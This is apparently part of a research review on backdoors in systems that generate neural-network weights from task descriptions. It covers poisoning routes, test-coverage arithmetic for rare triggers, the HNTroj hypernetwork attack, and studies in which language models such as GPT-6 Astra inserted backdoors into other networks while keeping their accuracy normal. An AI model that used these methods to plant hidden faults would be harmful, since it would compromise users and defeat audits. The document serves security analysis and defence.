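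Generators that learn to copy saved networks may spread a fault less, because a generator that reproduces those networks one at a time has little tendency to blend a bad one into the others. In *Generative Modeling of Weights*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined four such generators and found that they mostly reproduced the networks they were trained on. For HyperDiffusion, which generates networks that encode three-dimensional shapes, 94.4% of outputs lay within a distance of 10 of some training network, although every two training networks were more than 50 apart.

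A generator that averages its training checkpoints would instead weaken a fault that appears in only one of them. The outputs of p-diff, another of the four systems, resembled averages of the 300 checkpoints in its training set. If one of 300 classifiers had $w_3 = -2$ and the rest had $w_3 = 0$, the average would be about −0.007, far too small to change a decision. None of the four systems takes a task description as input. Zeng and colleagues did not test hypernetworks that learn from task performance, so their findings apply more to reconstruction training than to supervised fine-tuning.

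### Points of entry

Zhao and colleagues write a generated adapter as $h(g(s))$, where $s$ is the text, $g$ is a frozen text encoder and $h$ is the hypernetwork. A fault in $g$ or $h$ could make the output depend on a trigger in the text. Faults can also enter earlier, through the saved networks or task data that the generator learns from.

Developers usually take the text encoder ready-made. Text-to-LoRA uses gte-large-en-v1.5, Drag-and-Drop LLMs uses Sentence-BERT, and Tina uses CLIP's text encoder. A compromised encoder could turn a chosen description into the vector for a different task, and the generator would then produce a working adapter for the wrong task. Tests of Text-to-LoRA with mismatched descriptions showed that this can be worse than using no adapter at all.

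An encoder can only select among the networks that the generator can already produce. It would therefore be hard to add a hidden response to an input trigger by changing the encoder alone, unless the generator happened to produce vulnerable weights for some unusual vector. Researchers have built poisoned text encoders for image generators, where the encoder has a similar role.

Whoever trains or republishes a generator can alter its weights directly. Changing the training code is a less obvious route. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov considered an attacker who can change only the code that computes the training error and who never sees the data or the finished model. In their experiments, the altered code created poisoned examples during training. One resulting model counted the faces in a photograph and, when triggered, covertly identified particular people.

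Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted in 2020 that the tests in three popular code repositories checked the shape of the computed error but not its value. Careful inspection of the code could still reveal an attack on that computation. Shared code would also matter for weight generators, because several groups have built on the same design.

A generator that learns by reconstructing a collection of checkpoints could copy a backdoor from somebody else's adapter. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes that public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of community adapters, which users often run after only a quick check. It also shows that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor into an adapter. If such an adapter entered the generator's collection, its task description would become the description trigger, and the attacker would not have to train the generator.

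The backdoor would also have to survive the copying. On PIQA, Text-to-LoRA's largest generator scored 69.6%, close to the overfitted original's 69.9%, but the smallest scored 84.2%. Charakorn and colleagues think that imperfect copying may have corrected some of the overfitting. It might weaken a backdoor in the same way, though the comparison is loose because overfitting affects ordinary inputs and a backdoor doesn't.

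As the library grew from 16 to 479 tasks, the copying error rose and the generated adapters' performance fell to about 65% of the originals'. In that experiment, the generator received an arbitrary label for each task instead of a description.

Some developers make all the checkpoints themselves, so outsiders can't use this route unless they can access the data or the base model. Li and colleagues made Tina's training classifiers from a general model. A backdoor in that model could pass to most of the classifiers, so it would be less likely to depend on the description.

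A small part of the training data can determine how a generator handles one task. In pretraining, LatentSkill's generator learned only to produce adapters that let a language model reproduce or complete each document. It learned how an agent should act from 737 recorded runs covering eight skills, an average of about 92 runs per skill. Another research group had released both the recordings and the skill library. Anyone who altered the runs for one skill before their release would have changed most of what the generator learned about carrying out that skill.

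The unpoisoned data for other tasks could even help confine the fault. During joint training, they keep training the generator to produce sound networks for their own descriptions, much as von Oswald and colleagues' penalty does. In Text-to-LoRA, an attacker who poisoned one task would leave 478 others to limit the fault in this way.

### Suppliers, poisoned sources and accidents

A malicious supplier has the most control because they can choose the descriptions in $C^*$, train the generator to behave well on all others, test the result and try again. If they know a customer's descriptions in advance, as with a fixed set of safety policies, they can target the exact wording without having to account for paraphrases.

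Christiano and colleagues make the trigger random in their game, because an attacker who chose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. Their positive results about defence therefore do not extend to a supplier who picks the descriptions.

In a poisoned-source attack, an honest developer uses an adapter, dataset or code that somebody else has tampered with. The attacker usually can't see the rest of the training data or check the finished generator, and has to hope that the fault survives training without affecting too many other task descriptions. The developer can help an investigator by handing over the training data and earlier versions of the generator. Christiano and colleagues suggest that such access might make a trigger detectable even when it is well hidden in the finished model.

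A generator can also fail by accident, most likely on descriptions unlike those in training, such as Tina's lists of entirely new classes. A change of format can be enough, as Liang and colleagues found when they added answers to the questions in the conditioning input. The resulting networks perform poorly on ordinary data, so a test would catch the fault if somebody ran it on a network generated from an affected description.

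An accident is less likely to produce a precise combination of description trigger and input trigger, but honest training can leave similar weaknesses. In the toy example, training only on ordinary payments would not push the generator to set $w_3$ to zero. The generator might output a negative $w_3$ for some descriptions, and a fraudster could discover the code even though nobody had planted it. More training on rare descriptions could repair an openly bad network, but it would correct this weakness only if some of the payments contained the code.

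## How many tests it would take to find the fault

To test a weight generator, someone picks a number of descriptions, generates a network from each and measures how well the networks perform. This can expose a description-triggered backdoor only if at least one of those descriptions is in the triggering set $C^*$. If each description has probability $p$ of being in $C^*$, the probability that $n$ descriptions all miss it is

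$$(1-p)^n$$

Suppose $p$, the chance that a single test finds the fault, is 1 in 10,000. A thousand tests all miss with probability $0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.905$, so the tester has roughly one chance in ten of finding the fault. A 95% chance takes about 30,000 tests, or $3/p$ as a rule of thumb.

| Share of descriptions that trigger the fault | Chance with 30 tests | Chance with 1,000 tests | Chance with 10,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance |
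|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 63% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 9.5% | 63% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 1% | about 3 million |

Ordinary testing works well against a fault that affects one description in a hundred. It also works if users can choose only from a short fixed list, such as the 256 combinations of eight safety policies.

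The formula assumes that the tester draws each description independently and recognises every compromised network that results. Text-to-LoRA's training set has 479 × 128 = 61,312 descriptions, and that many independent draws would hit a one-in-10,000 fault with a probability of 99.8%. But if the fault covers a whole task, either all 128 descriptions of that task trigger it or none do. The set is then equivalent to only 479 independent draws, and the probability falls to 4.7%.

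### Faults that also need an input trigger

If the emitted network misbehaves only when its data contain an input trigger, the search becomes much longer. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 test inputs contains the trigger, and that the tester runs 1,000 inputs through each network. A network generated from a triggering description then reveals its fault with a probability of only $1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$. The chance that any one tested description exposes the fault is

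$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.095 \approx 0.0000095$$

A tester who tries a thousand descriptions, with a thousand inputs for each, has about a 1% chance of finding the fault. A 95% chance takes about 315,000 descriptions and 315 million inputs. Trying a million descriptions with one input each would still give only a 1% chance, so dividing the inputs differently makes little difference.

This calculation assumes that inputs are independent of one another and of the description, that the trigger always works, and that the tester notices the result. The last assumption is optimistic, because a classifier that is 90% accurate makes about 100 ordinary errors in 1,000 inputs, and one triggered error would be hard to pick out among them. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in the tester's data, and then no number of tests on those data will find it.

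Generating the networks takes much less computation than testing them. Charakorn and colleagues estimate that generating an adapter with the medium-sized version of Text-to-LoRA takes about 3.5% of the computation that Mistral-7B needs to read one 64-token question. Reading 315 million such questions would take about $2.6 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations. A processor running at 200 trillion operations a second would need 15 days, plus the time to write the answers. A well-funded tester could afford that. If each trigger occurred once in a million cases instead of once in 10,000, the same processor would need about 390 years.

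### What developers have tested

The teams that build weight generators want to measure average performance. A small sample of tasks is often enough for that, but it provides little evidence about rare faults.

Text-to-LoRA's thirty test descriptions would have a 0.3% chance of triggering a fault that affects one in 10,000 descriptions. If all thirty resulting adapters are sound, a tester can rule out with 95% confidence only faults that affect at least 9.5% of descriptions. If the three descriptions for each benchmark either all trigger the fault or all fail to, the thirty count as only ten independent tests, and the 9.5% threshold rises to 26%.

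The benchmarks also cover a narrower range of tasks than the generator's training. Most are multiple-choice tests, as Charakorn and colleagues point out, whereas the training tasks include picking out disease names and detecting attacks on people's identity. A fault confined to medical text extraction would not affect any of the ten scores.

Even a test that triggers the backdoor might not reveal it, because each published score is an average over three adapters. If one of the three adapters for ARC-Challenge scored 40% instead of 77.5%, the average would fall by 12.5 points. Training without a backdoor can produce changes nearly as large. When the researchers increased the number of training tasks from 128 to 479, the smallest version's score on MBPP, the Python benchmark, fell from 47.3% to 36.6%. They suggest this version was too small to benefit from the extra tasks.

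Drag-and-Drop LLMs has results on fourteen test sets, but they come from several generators. For common-sense reasoning, Liang and colleagues held out one of seven datasets at a time and trained a generator on the other six. Each of the seven main results therefore comes from a different generator, and only one new dataset could have revealed a backdoor in any one of them.

Because this system takes questions in batches, a tester can check many possible triggers with each network. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is a trigger, and that it works even when the other 127 questions in its batch are ordinary. A batch of 128 then has a 1.3% chance of containing a trigger, so 235 batches give a 95% chance of including at least one. The tester still has to draw about 30,000 questions, but needs to generate and test only 235 networks. This saving would disappear if the trigger had to make up most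 of the batch.

The largest of these evaluations is for SHINE, which generates an adapter from a document. Liu and colleagues built a test set of 10,000 documents with 15 questions about each. If one document in 10,000 triggers a fault, a sample of that size would have a 63% chance of including such a document. If the adapter also needed an input trigger that occurs in one question in 10,000, the chance of exposing the fault would be about 0.15%.

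A tester could include the affected document and still miss the fault. SHINE averaged 55.6 out of 100 on the test set, using a measure of how closely the words of each answer match the correct one. If the adapter for one document failed on all 15 questions, the average would drop by only about 0.006 points. The tester would have to look at the documents individually, and even then the fault might not stand out, because an ordinary adapter already gets many answers wrong.

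The way Liu and colleagues made the test set may also have removed some unusual documents. A language model wrote the questions and checked the answers, and the researchers discarded documents that repeatedly failed the check or had unsuitable content. This is a sensible way to get reliable questions, but it could remove a document that triggers a fault.

A separate test of SHINE shows how easily a few failures can be mistaken for noise. Liu and colleagues measured how well the model could reproduce articles of different lengths from its adapters, and found worse average results at around 100 tokens. Because the median was still good, they attributed this to some meaningless texts in the dataset. They are probably right, but a few compromised adapters would produce the same pattern, and only examining the individual texts could distinguish the two explanations.

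### Rare in testing and rare in use

A trigger too rare for testers to find is also rare in use, which is a serious reason to worry less about it. Suppose one description in 10,000 sets off the trigger, and users choose descriptions the same way testers do. A thousand tests would then have a 9.5% chance of finding the fault, and the first thousand networks that users generate would have the same chance of including a compromised one. For a generator with few users, this risk may matter less than its everyday mistakes. But a public service that generated a million networks would produce about 100 compromised ones.

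The objection fails if an attacker can predict the description, as with a fixed safety policy, or choose it, as with a document the attacker sends to the victim. The trigger might then appear in only one test in a billion and still be certain to appear in the victim's request. The tester would learn almost nothing about that victim's risk, because the tester and the victim draw descriptions from different distributions.

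Customers can also test the networks they receive. Suppose a customer asks for a fraud classifier and has 200 correctly labeled payments to test it on. A sound classifier gets about 180 right, and an openly bad one gets about 120. The customer will see the fault at once, although someone testing the generator on random descriptions might have needed 30,000 networks to find it.

Many customers may not be able to run this check, because the people with the most reason to use a weight generator are those who lack the labelled data needed to test its output. Still, testing takes much less data than training. Liang and colleagues used up to 5,000 examples to train each common-sense adapter, but a customer could detect a large drop in accuracy with a couple of hundred.

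The customer's 200 payments are much less likely to reveal the fault if the network also has an input trigger. If one payment in 10,000 contains the trigger, the chance that any of the 200 does is 2%. The attacker can still set off the fault at any time by putting the trigger in a payment.

### When many users share a fault

Suppose 100 companies each need a classifier for the same task, and each classifier has a 1% chance of being compromised. If the companies train their classifiers separately and the faults are independent, the expected number of compromised classifiers is one. The chance that at least one is compromised is 63%, but the chance of all 100 being compromised is $0.01^{100}$, which is effectively zero.

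Suppose all 100 companies give the same description to one generator. The expected number of compromised classifiers is still one, but there is a 99% chance that none is compromised and a 1% chance that all are. A regulator who looked only at the average rate would see no difference between the two arrangements, although only the shared generator could expose the whole industry to the same attack.

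Comparing classifiers is also less informative when 100 companies get them from a shared generator such as Text-to-LoRA, because all 100 get the same wrong answer on a suspicious payment. If the classifiers were trained separately, one compromised classifier might disagree with the other 99. Tina starts from random noise, so each company would get somewhat different weights, but a fault tied to the description could still appear in all of them.

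Sharing a classifier makes a fault easier to detect if the companies pool their results. If each of the 100 companies runs 1,000 payments through the same compromised classifier, together they test it on 100,000, and a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 payments is almost certain to appear. If the companies trained their classifiers separately and only one was compromised, that one would be tested on only 1,000 payments, and the trigger would have a 9.5% chance of appearing. A company that finds a shared fault can also warn the other 99.

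The contrast is smaller in practice. Separately trained networks may share a base model, a dataset or training code, and a backdoor in any of these could reach all the networks. Companies that use the same generator may word their requests differently, so a narrow trigger might affect only some of them. Using two generators from unrelated suppliers would restore some independence and let a company compare two answers to the same question.

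### Choosing better tests

A tester can improve the odds of finding the fault by choosing descriptions for their meaning instead of drawing them at random. One way is to turn a large collection of descriptions into vectors with a text encoder, sort the vectors into 1,000 groups and test one description from each. Suppose a fault fills one group that receives only 1 in 10,000 requests. A thousand random tests would have a 9.5% chance of finding it, but one test per group would be certain to find it. If the fault fills only a tenth of the group, the chances fall to 1% for random tests and 10% for one test per group.

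This method works best against faults that spread to related tasks. Because Text-to-LoRA's adapters cluster by meaning, a test on one programming task might reveal a broad fault that also affects another. The method offers little protection against a trigger that depends on one exact phrase. The tester should use a different encoder from the generator's, because a compromised encoder could put the triggering description in the wrong group.

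A paraphrase sweep looks for faults that depend on a description's exact wording. The tester rewrites one important description many times and generates a network from each version. If 5% of versions trigger a fault, three versions give a 14% chance of including at least one that does, and 59 versions give a 95% chance. All the versions should produce similar networks, so the tester can look for outliers without knowing in advance how good a sound network would be.

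Some variation between descriptions is normal, so a sweep could not treat every three-point drop as suspicious. In the experiment with nine adapters, the medium-sized Text-to-LoRA generator averaged 73.5% with descriptions from its training set and 70.2% with new ones, while the largest version did slightly better with the new ones. A sweep would also miss a trigger that covers every paraphrase, since no wording would stand out. The tester should write new paraphrases, because a malicious supplier could make the generator behave well on all the published ones.

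Testing at the point of use means checking the network that the customer is about to run. The tester does not have to guess the triggering description, because the customer has already supplied it. If the input trigger occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the tester needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of encountering it, compared with 315 million when the tester has to find both triggers.

For a classifier that a bank will use for a year, 30,000 test inputs is reasonable, but it is far too many for an adapter that an agent uses once. The bank's test would also have to include the code that the attacker chose. If ordinary payments never contain that code, the tester has to examine the weights or search for the trigger directly.

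## Experiments on systems that write weights

Two groups of experiments come closest to testing a weight generator in which particular task descriptions can trigger a fault. In the first, the attacker poisons a real hypernetwork but wants the fault to appear for every conditioning input. In the second, language models change a network's weights by following written instructions. Whether the resulting network has a backdoor depends on how the instructions are worded, but the instructions that produce one request it openly.

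### Poisoning a hypernetwork in federated learning

Federated learning lets many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a model together without sharing their data. A server sends out a model, each client trains it briefly on its own data, and the server combines the resulting changes. A single model can suit some clients badly because their data differ, so in one personalised version the server uses a hypernetwork to produce a separate model for each client. *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?* (Lai, Phan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on this version, called HNTroj, which was presented at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023.

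The conditioning input is a descriptor $v_i$, a list of numbers that the server learns for client $i$. In each round, the server picks some clients and sends each one its generated weights, $h(v_i;\, \phi)$. The client trains these weights for a few steps and returns the change in them. The server then adjusts $\phi$ and the descriptor so that the hypernetwork's output for that client moves in the direction of that change.

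HNTroj's attacker controls a few clients but cannot see $\phi$, the descriptors or the other clients' data. The attacker first trains a classifier, $X$, that contains an input trigger. Whenever the server picks a compromised client $c$, that client returns

$$\Delta_c = \psi\,\big[X - h(v_c;\, \phi)\big]$$

where $\psi$ is a random fraction between $a$ and $b$. Every compromised client therefore pulls towards the same model in every round. If $M$ is the set of compromised clients and $\theta_i^*$ is the model that would suit honest client $i$ best, the server's training approximately minimises

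$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_{c \in M} \big\|X - h(v_c;\, \phi)\big\|^2 + \sum_{i \notin M} \big\|\theta_i^* - h(v_i;\, \phi)\big\|^2\Big)$$

The compromised clients all share one target, while the honest clients' targets differ. $X$ also classifies ordinary pictures fairly well. Since the honest clients have no pictures with the trigger, their training doesn't directly penalize the backdoor, just as ordinary payments didn't directly penalize $w_3$ in the earlier toy example.

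To see how the pull works, suppose one weight is 10 in $X$ and the hypernetwork outputs 4 for a compromised client. With $\psi = 0.5$, the client returns half the gap of 6, which is 3. If the hypernetwork's output changes by exactly that amount, it is 7 in the next round and the gap is 3. After another such round, the gap is 1.5.

Lai and colleagues' Theorem 1 puts a limit on the remaining gap. Let $\theta_c$ be the model that the hypernetwork emits for client $c$ after the client has returned $\Delta_c$, and let $\xi$ be the error with which the hypernetwork followed that request. Then

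$$\|\theta_c - X\| \le \Big(\frac{1}{a} - 1\Big)\|\Delta_c\| + \|\xi\|$$

The proof starts from the client's formula, which makes $X$ equal to the old output plus $\Delta_c/\psi$. The new output equals the old output plus $\Delta_c + \xi$. Subtracting $X$ from the new output leaves $(1 - 1/\psi)\,\Delta_c + \xi$, and $\psi$ is at least $a$. In the single-weight example, $a = 0.5$ and $\xi = 0$ give a limit of $(2 - 1) \times 3 = 3$, which equals the gap that remained.

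The theorem covers only the models that the hypernetwork generates for compromised clients, which the attacker already controls. It also assumes that $\xi$ is small, meaning the hypernetwork does roughly what the client requests. It gives no bound for honest clients, so the evidence that the backdoor reaches them comes from the experiments.

A very simple hypernetwork shows how training on a compromised client could change the weights generated for other clients. Suppose $h(v;\, \phi) = \phi v$, where $\phi$ is a matrix and every descriptor has length 1. A training step that moves the output for the compromised client's descriptor $v_c$ by $\delta$ then moves the output for another client's descriptor $v_i$ by $(v_c \cdot v_i)\,\delta$. If the two descriptors have a similarity of 0.9, the other client receives 90% of the shift, and if they are at right angles, it receives none. Real hypernetworks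 have several layers, and some of their weights affect every output, so the shift can spread further.

### Success rates and accuracy

Lai and colleagues tested HNTroj with 100 clients on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothing. Each client had pictures from only two of the ten classes, and its model was a small four-layer image classifier. The trigger was a slight warping of the whole picture, almost invisible to people, and the attacker wanted the classifiers to assign every warped picture to one particular class.

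Ordinary data poisoning was also tested for comparison. In this attack, compromised clients train on their own pictures plus warped, mislabelled ones and return the resulting changes, which do not consistently move towards a single model. The table gives the average attack success rate (%) on CIFAR-10 with no defence.

| Compromised clients out of 100 | HNTroj | Data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.92 | 10.58 |
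| 5 | 64.00 | 17.87 |
| 10 | 70.38 | 29.90 |
| 15 | 73.45 | 41.53 |
| 20 | 75.70 | 50.57 |

The first compromised client accounts for most of HNTroj's success rate. Adding nineteen more raises the rate by about 32 points, which is still short of the 85.92% that $X$ itself achieves.

The 10.58% success rate probably means that data poisoning with one client had no effect. The paper's formula for the success rate counts all of a client's test pictures, including those that already belong to the target class. With ten classes of equal size, those make up about 10% of the pictures, so a system without a backdoor would also score about 10%. HNTroj's 43.92% is far above that.

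The experiment gave the attacker an advantage in data. $X$ had 10,000 training pictures of its own, while the 100 clients had 40,000 between them, an average of 400 each. Someone who took over a single phone would have to collect a dataset as large as $X$'s elsewhere.

The attack also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. The clients' models averaged 76.89%, on average 6.11 points below a system trained without poisoning. Lai and colleagues argue that the server would not notice, because it never sees the clean system and because accuracy did not drop suddenly during training. That is reasonable if someone trains such a system only once, but a company that got 83% from a similar system the year before would have grounds to investigate 77%.

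### Two defences

Many defences in federated learning look for clients whose changes differ from everyone else's. This works best if all the clients start from the same model, but a hypernetwork gives each client a different one, so honest changes can also vary widely in size and direction. When Lai and colleagues applied one existing defence directly to the clients' changes, accuracy fell to chance on several datasets, so they adapted two other defences to act on the changes each client causes in $\phi$.

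The first defence, trimming, measures the size of each client's effect on $\phi$ and discards the largest and smallest. With one to ten compromised clients, it lowered the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 by 39.72% on average. With 15 to 20, the rate stayed between 51.70% and 70.55% however much the server trimmed. Heavy trimming also removed honest contributions, and average accuracy fell from 79.75% to 67.66% and 62.29% at the two heaviest settings. Accuracy at these settings was higher when more clients were compromised, because $X$ is a decent classifier and more of the changes towards it got past the trimming.

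The second defence is based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one participant can affect a result. The server caps each client's effect on $\phi$ and adds random noise to the total. With ten compromised clients on CIFAR-10, the best setting cut the attack's success rate to 12.88%, close to the rate for an uncompromised system, but accuracy dropped by 13.45%. At a weak setting, the success rate was 71.74%, about the same as with no defence.

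A real operator would struggle to find the best setting. Lai and colleagues chose it with a score that rewards high accuracy and a low attack success rate, but an operator who does not know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate. To an operator who measured only accuracy, a weak setting would usually look better.

They conclude that an attacker needs at least 15 compromised clients in 100 to succeed regardless of the defence. That would take a large conspiracy in a consortium of 100 hospitals, but in an app that anyone can join, one person might register 15 accounts.

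The defences did better in some ways on Fashion-MNIST, where the hypernetwork finished learning about ten times faster, so compromised clients had fewer rounds to take part in. Data poisoning failed entirely. The noise-based defence showed promise against HNTroj, but trimming again did not stop it.

### How much depends on the descriptor

HNTroj's success rates are averages, and the backdoor worked better on some clients than on others. With one compromised client and the noise-based defence in place, the success rate exceeded 40% for 10 honest clients on CIFAR-10 and for 22 on Fashion-MNIST.

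Some of these clients may not have had a backdoor. Since each client has two of the ten classes, about 20 of the 100 would have the target class. If half of such a client's test pictures belong to the target class and the formula counts them, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 50%. Comparing the same clients with and without the attack would show how many were affected.

Where the unevenness is real, the compromised updates changed the hypernetwork's output more for some descriptors than for others, as in the simple hypernetwork above. The fault then depends on the conditioning input, but nobody chose which clients it would affect. The attack is meant to infect every client's model regardless of its descriptor. In terms of the earlier definition, $C^*$ is meant to contain every descriptor, and $\varepsilon$ is close to 1.

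A backdoor of this kind is easier to test for than one with a hidden trigger in the task description, because the tester can generate a model for any client and then only has to find the input trigger. However, ordinary test data might never include a deliberately warped image.

Lai and colleagues propose, as future work, using several trojaned models suited to different compromised clients. The hypernetwork would then learn to generate different trojaned models for different descriptors. That would be a step towards a description trigger, because the attacker would choose which descriptor leads to which fault. But the aim would still be to infect more clients, whereas a selective attack also has to keep the other clients' models sound. An attacker who could see the descriptors and $\phi$ could do this with von Oswald and colleagues' penalty, but the server hides both from clients.

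Lai and colleagues also considered an attacker with full access to the hypernetwork, but called that setting unrealistic and used it only to estimate the greatest possible risk. They are probably right about federated learning, where the server is the honest party. But a company that sells or publishes a weight generator has full access to it, and could probably achieve more than HNTroj's results show. *Lurking in the shadows* (2024) cites HNTroj and presents another backdoor attack on personalised federated learning.

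### Language models that edit weights on request

A general-purpose language model can also write weights when given an instruction and a network's original weights, which together form its conditioning input. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described this approach in a blog post on 2 November 2026 and called it weight-space programming, as Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* reports. The model reads and writes the weights directly, following a specification in ordinary language, without gradient descent, according to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026).

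In Takehi and colleagues' best-known example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra changed 131,072 weights (0.016%) of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Qwen's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Qwen had been getting stuck in repetition, and 85 of its first 96 test answers reached the length limit. Gemma 3 270M, another small model, seldom got stuck, and Astra could raise its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The edit to Qwen therefore seems to have removed an obstacle to using an ability it already had.

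A backdoor is a different kind of change because the network has to acquire a new response. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested whether language models could make such a change. They gave five models the weights of a trained network and a written instruction describing the trigger and its intended outcome. The models received no examples of the task, could not run the network, and got no feedback on their edits.

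The experiments used three target networks. A small classifier of handwritten digits, with about 235,000 weights, had to output 0 whenever a white patch appeared in the corner. ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, had to label any picture with a white patch as an aeroplane. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about 494 million weights, sorted news articles into four categories and had to label an article as sport if a certain word appeared at the end.

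GPT-6 Astra inserted a backdoor into all three models with an attack success rate of 100%. In the digit classifier it changed six weights, and accuracy stayed at 94.99%. In ResNet-18 it changed 83,407 weights (0.75%), and accuracy fell from 91.96% to 90.53%. In the Qwen model it changed 119,300 weights (0.02%), and accuracy fell from 94.79% to 94.50%.

That last drop amounts to about 22 extra errors in 7,600 articles, too few to arouse suspicion. The drop for ResNet-18 amounts to 143 extra errors in 10,000 pictures. Someone with the original network could notice this, but someone with only the edited network would have little reason to question an accuracy of 90.53%. Wang and colleagues also backdoored ResNet-18 in the usual way, by training it on poisoned data. That network had nearly the same accuracy, 90.67%, but a lower attack success rate, 94.58%.

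Astra was much better at this than the other four models. All five succeeded with the digit classifier and left its accuracy unchanged. The table shows their results for the two larger networks, in percent.

| Editor | ResNet-18, attack success | ResNet-18, clean accuracy | Qwen, attack success | Qwen, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 1.29 | 91.96 | 0.94 | 94.79 |
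| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 90.53 | 100 | 94.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 83.54 | 0.88 | 94.45 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 | 85.83 | 0.94 | 80.73 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 69.47 | 3.45 | 75.52 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1.29 | 91.60 | 0.99 | 94.75 |

Three of the four successful edits to ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by at least 6 points, so an ordinary test would probably have detected them. DeepSeek's version also labelled 24.41% of the other ordinary pictures as aeroplanes. Only Astra's edits combined a reliable backdoor with normal accuracy in all three networks.

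The number of changed weights poorly predicted the harm. DeepSeek changed 29,769 weights in ResNet-18, fewer than any other successful editor, and did the most damage. Hy4 changed more than 11 million weights in the Qwen model and produced no backdoor. Counting changes would be even less useful for a generated LoRA adapter, because the product $BA$ normally alters almost every entry of the matrix it is added to, whether or not the adapter is harmless.

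The 100% success rates describe finished networks, in which the trigger worked on all 2,250 test pictures for each image classifier and on all 1,710 test articles for the Qwen model. These rates do not imply that Astra would succeed every time somebody asked. Wang and colleagues had incomplete records of the editing attempts, so they could not estimate how often a new request would succeed or how often a model would refuse.

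### Feedback and near misses

DeepSeek's failure with the Qwen model is only weakly reassuring, because a version of the same editor succeeded once it had examples and feedback. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash about 770 labelled reviews of films or businesses and let it test its edits as it worked. Its targets were three open language models with 0.8 to 3 billion weights. Each model had to classify reviews as positive or negative, but call positive reviews negative when the prompt ended with a standalone § symbol.

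Over 18 sessions, the average attack success rate was 99.21% on the kind of review the editor had seen and 97.55% on the other kind. Average accuracy on ordinary reviews rose by 0.29 points. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following changed by less than 1.7 points on average. A session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 in fees. The tasks and target networks differ from Wang and colleagues', so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, but it makes it hard to conclude that a failed attempt without feedback shows a lasting limit.

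Liu, Xu and colleagues also measured how narrow the trigger was by testing near misses, such as two symbols instead of one, or the symbol followed by a full stop. The editor's first attempts in each session raised the error rate on these too, by 24.7 to 54.5 points in the worst case. After several rounds of revision, the worst increase averaged between 3.5 and 3.8 points.

The triggers in this study were in the data, so the result does not show how sharply a weight generator could separate two task descriptions. It is still relevant to whether a narrow fault spreads to its neighbours. The fault spread at first, but the editor could confine it by testing the neighbours and trying again. A malicious supplier could use the same method to confine a backdoor to particular task descriptions.

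The fault was also less confined on unfamiliar text. When the editor had used business reviews, which are shorter and more uniform, near misses on film reviews raised errors by 8.75 to 10.50 points. When it had used film reviews, the fault stayed confined on both kinds. Testers therefore have a reason to try kinds of text that the supplier may not have used.

On ordinary reviews of the unfamiliar kind, the edited Llama model's error rate rose by 0.73 points on positive reviews and fell by 0.55 points on negative ones. These changes largely cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by only 0.09 points even though about 46 answers had changed. Liu, Xu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting errors separately for each class.

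They also recommend keeping signed records of where a model file came from and how it was made. Such a record can reveal that someone altered an ordinary file after release. For a generated adapter, it could also identify the generator and the input that produced the weights. But if the generator was already compromised when its supplier signed it, all of its compromised adapters would have valid records.

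### Requests that do not mention the backdoor

Some researchers doubt that language models understand the weights they edit. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* points out that a model may find a successful edit by search. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) cites an audit in which language models that seemed to read the weights of small image networks relied largely on simple arithmetic on the outermost layers and on memorised facts about common datasets. Hindustan Times quotes Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher not involved in the original work, as saying that Astra's abilities probably came from training on earlier experiments by people.

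*WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of editing, found that language models could write working control networks from scratch but lacked the precision to repair large language models without serious side effects. These doubts matter more to people who hope to have a language model inspect weights for backdoors than to an attacker, who needs only an edit that works. Wang and colleagues measured the finished networks and assumed nothing about how the editor had produced them.

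The edits can also be narrower than the requester expects. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), language models edited the weights of weaker ones to perform a task, and the edited models did about as well as fine-tuned ones. The improvement carried over to other wordings of the prompt only if the editor knew that those wordings would count towards its score. The edited network's behaviour depended on phrasing that an ordinary test might not vary, although nobody intended harm.

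Both backdoor studies used instructions that openly asked for a backdoor, which is their main limitation as evidence about hidden description triggers. Anyone who read the instructions would know what to look for in the returned network. The studies therefore show that a system that generates weights from text can produce a backdoored network with normal accuracy, but not that it can do so in response to a description that looks harmless.

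In a hidden version, a user would ask for something ordinary, such as better arithmetic, and the editor would add a backdoor only if the request contained a certain phrase. This would require a compromised editor. Wang and colleagues' results make both parts plausible, since a single word changed what the edited Qwen model did with an article, and Astra could write a backdoor into another network. Combining them is much harder than doing either alone, because the phrase would have to trigger a long, skilled task instead of a single wrong label. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' study, where the editor could concentrate on the backdoor, sessions averaged 46 turns.

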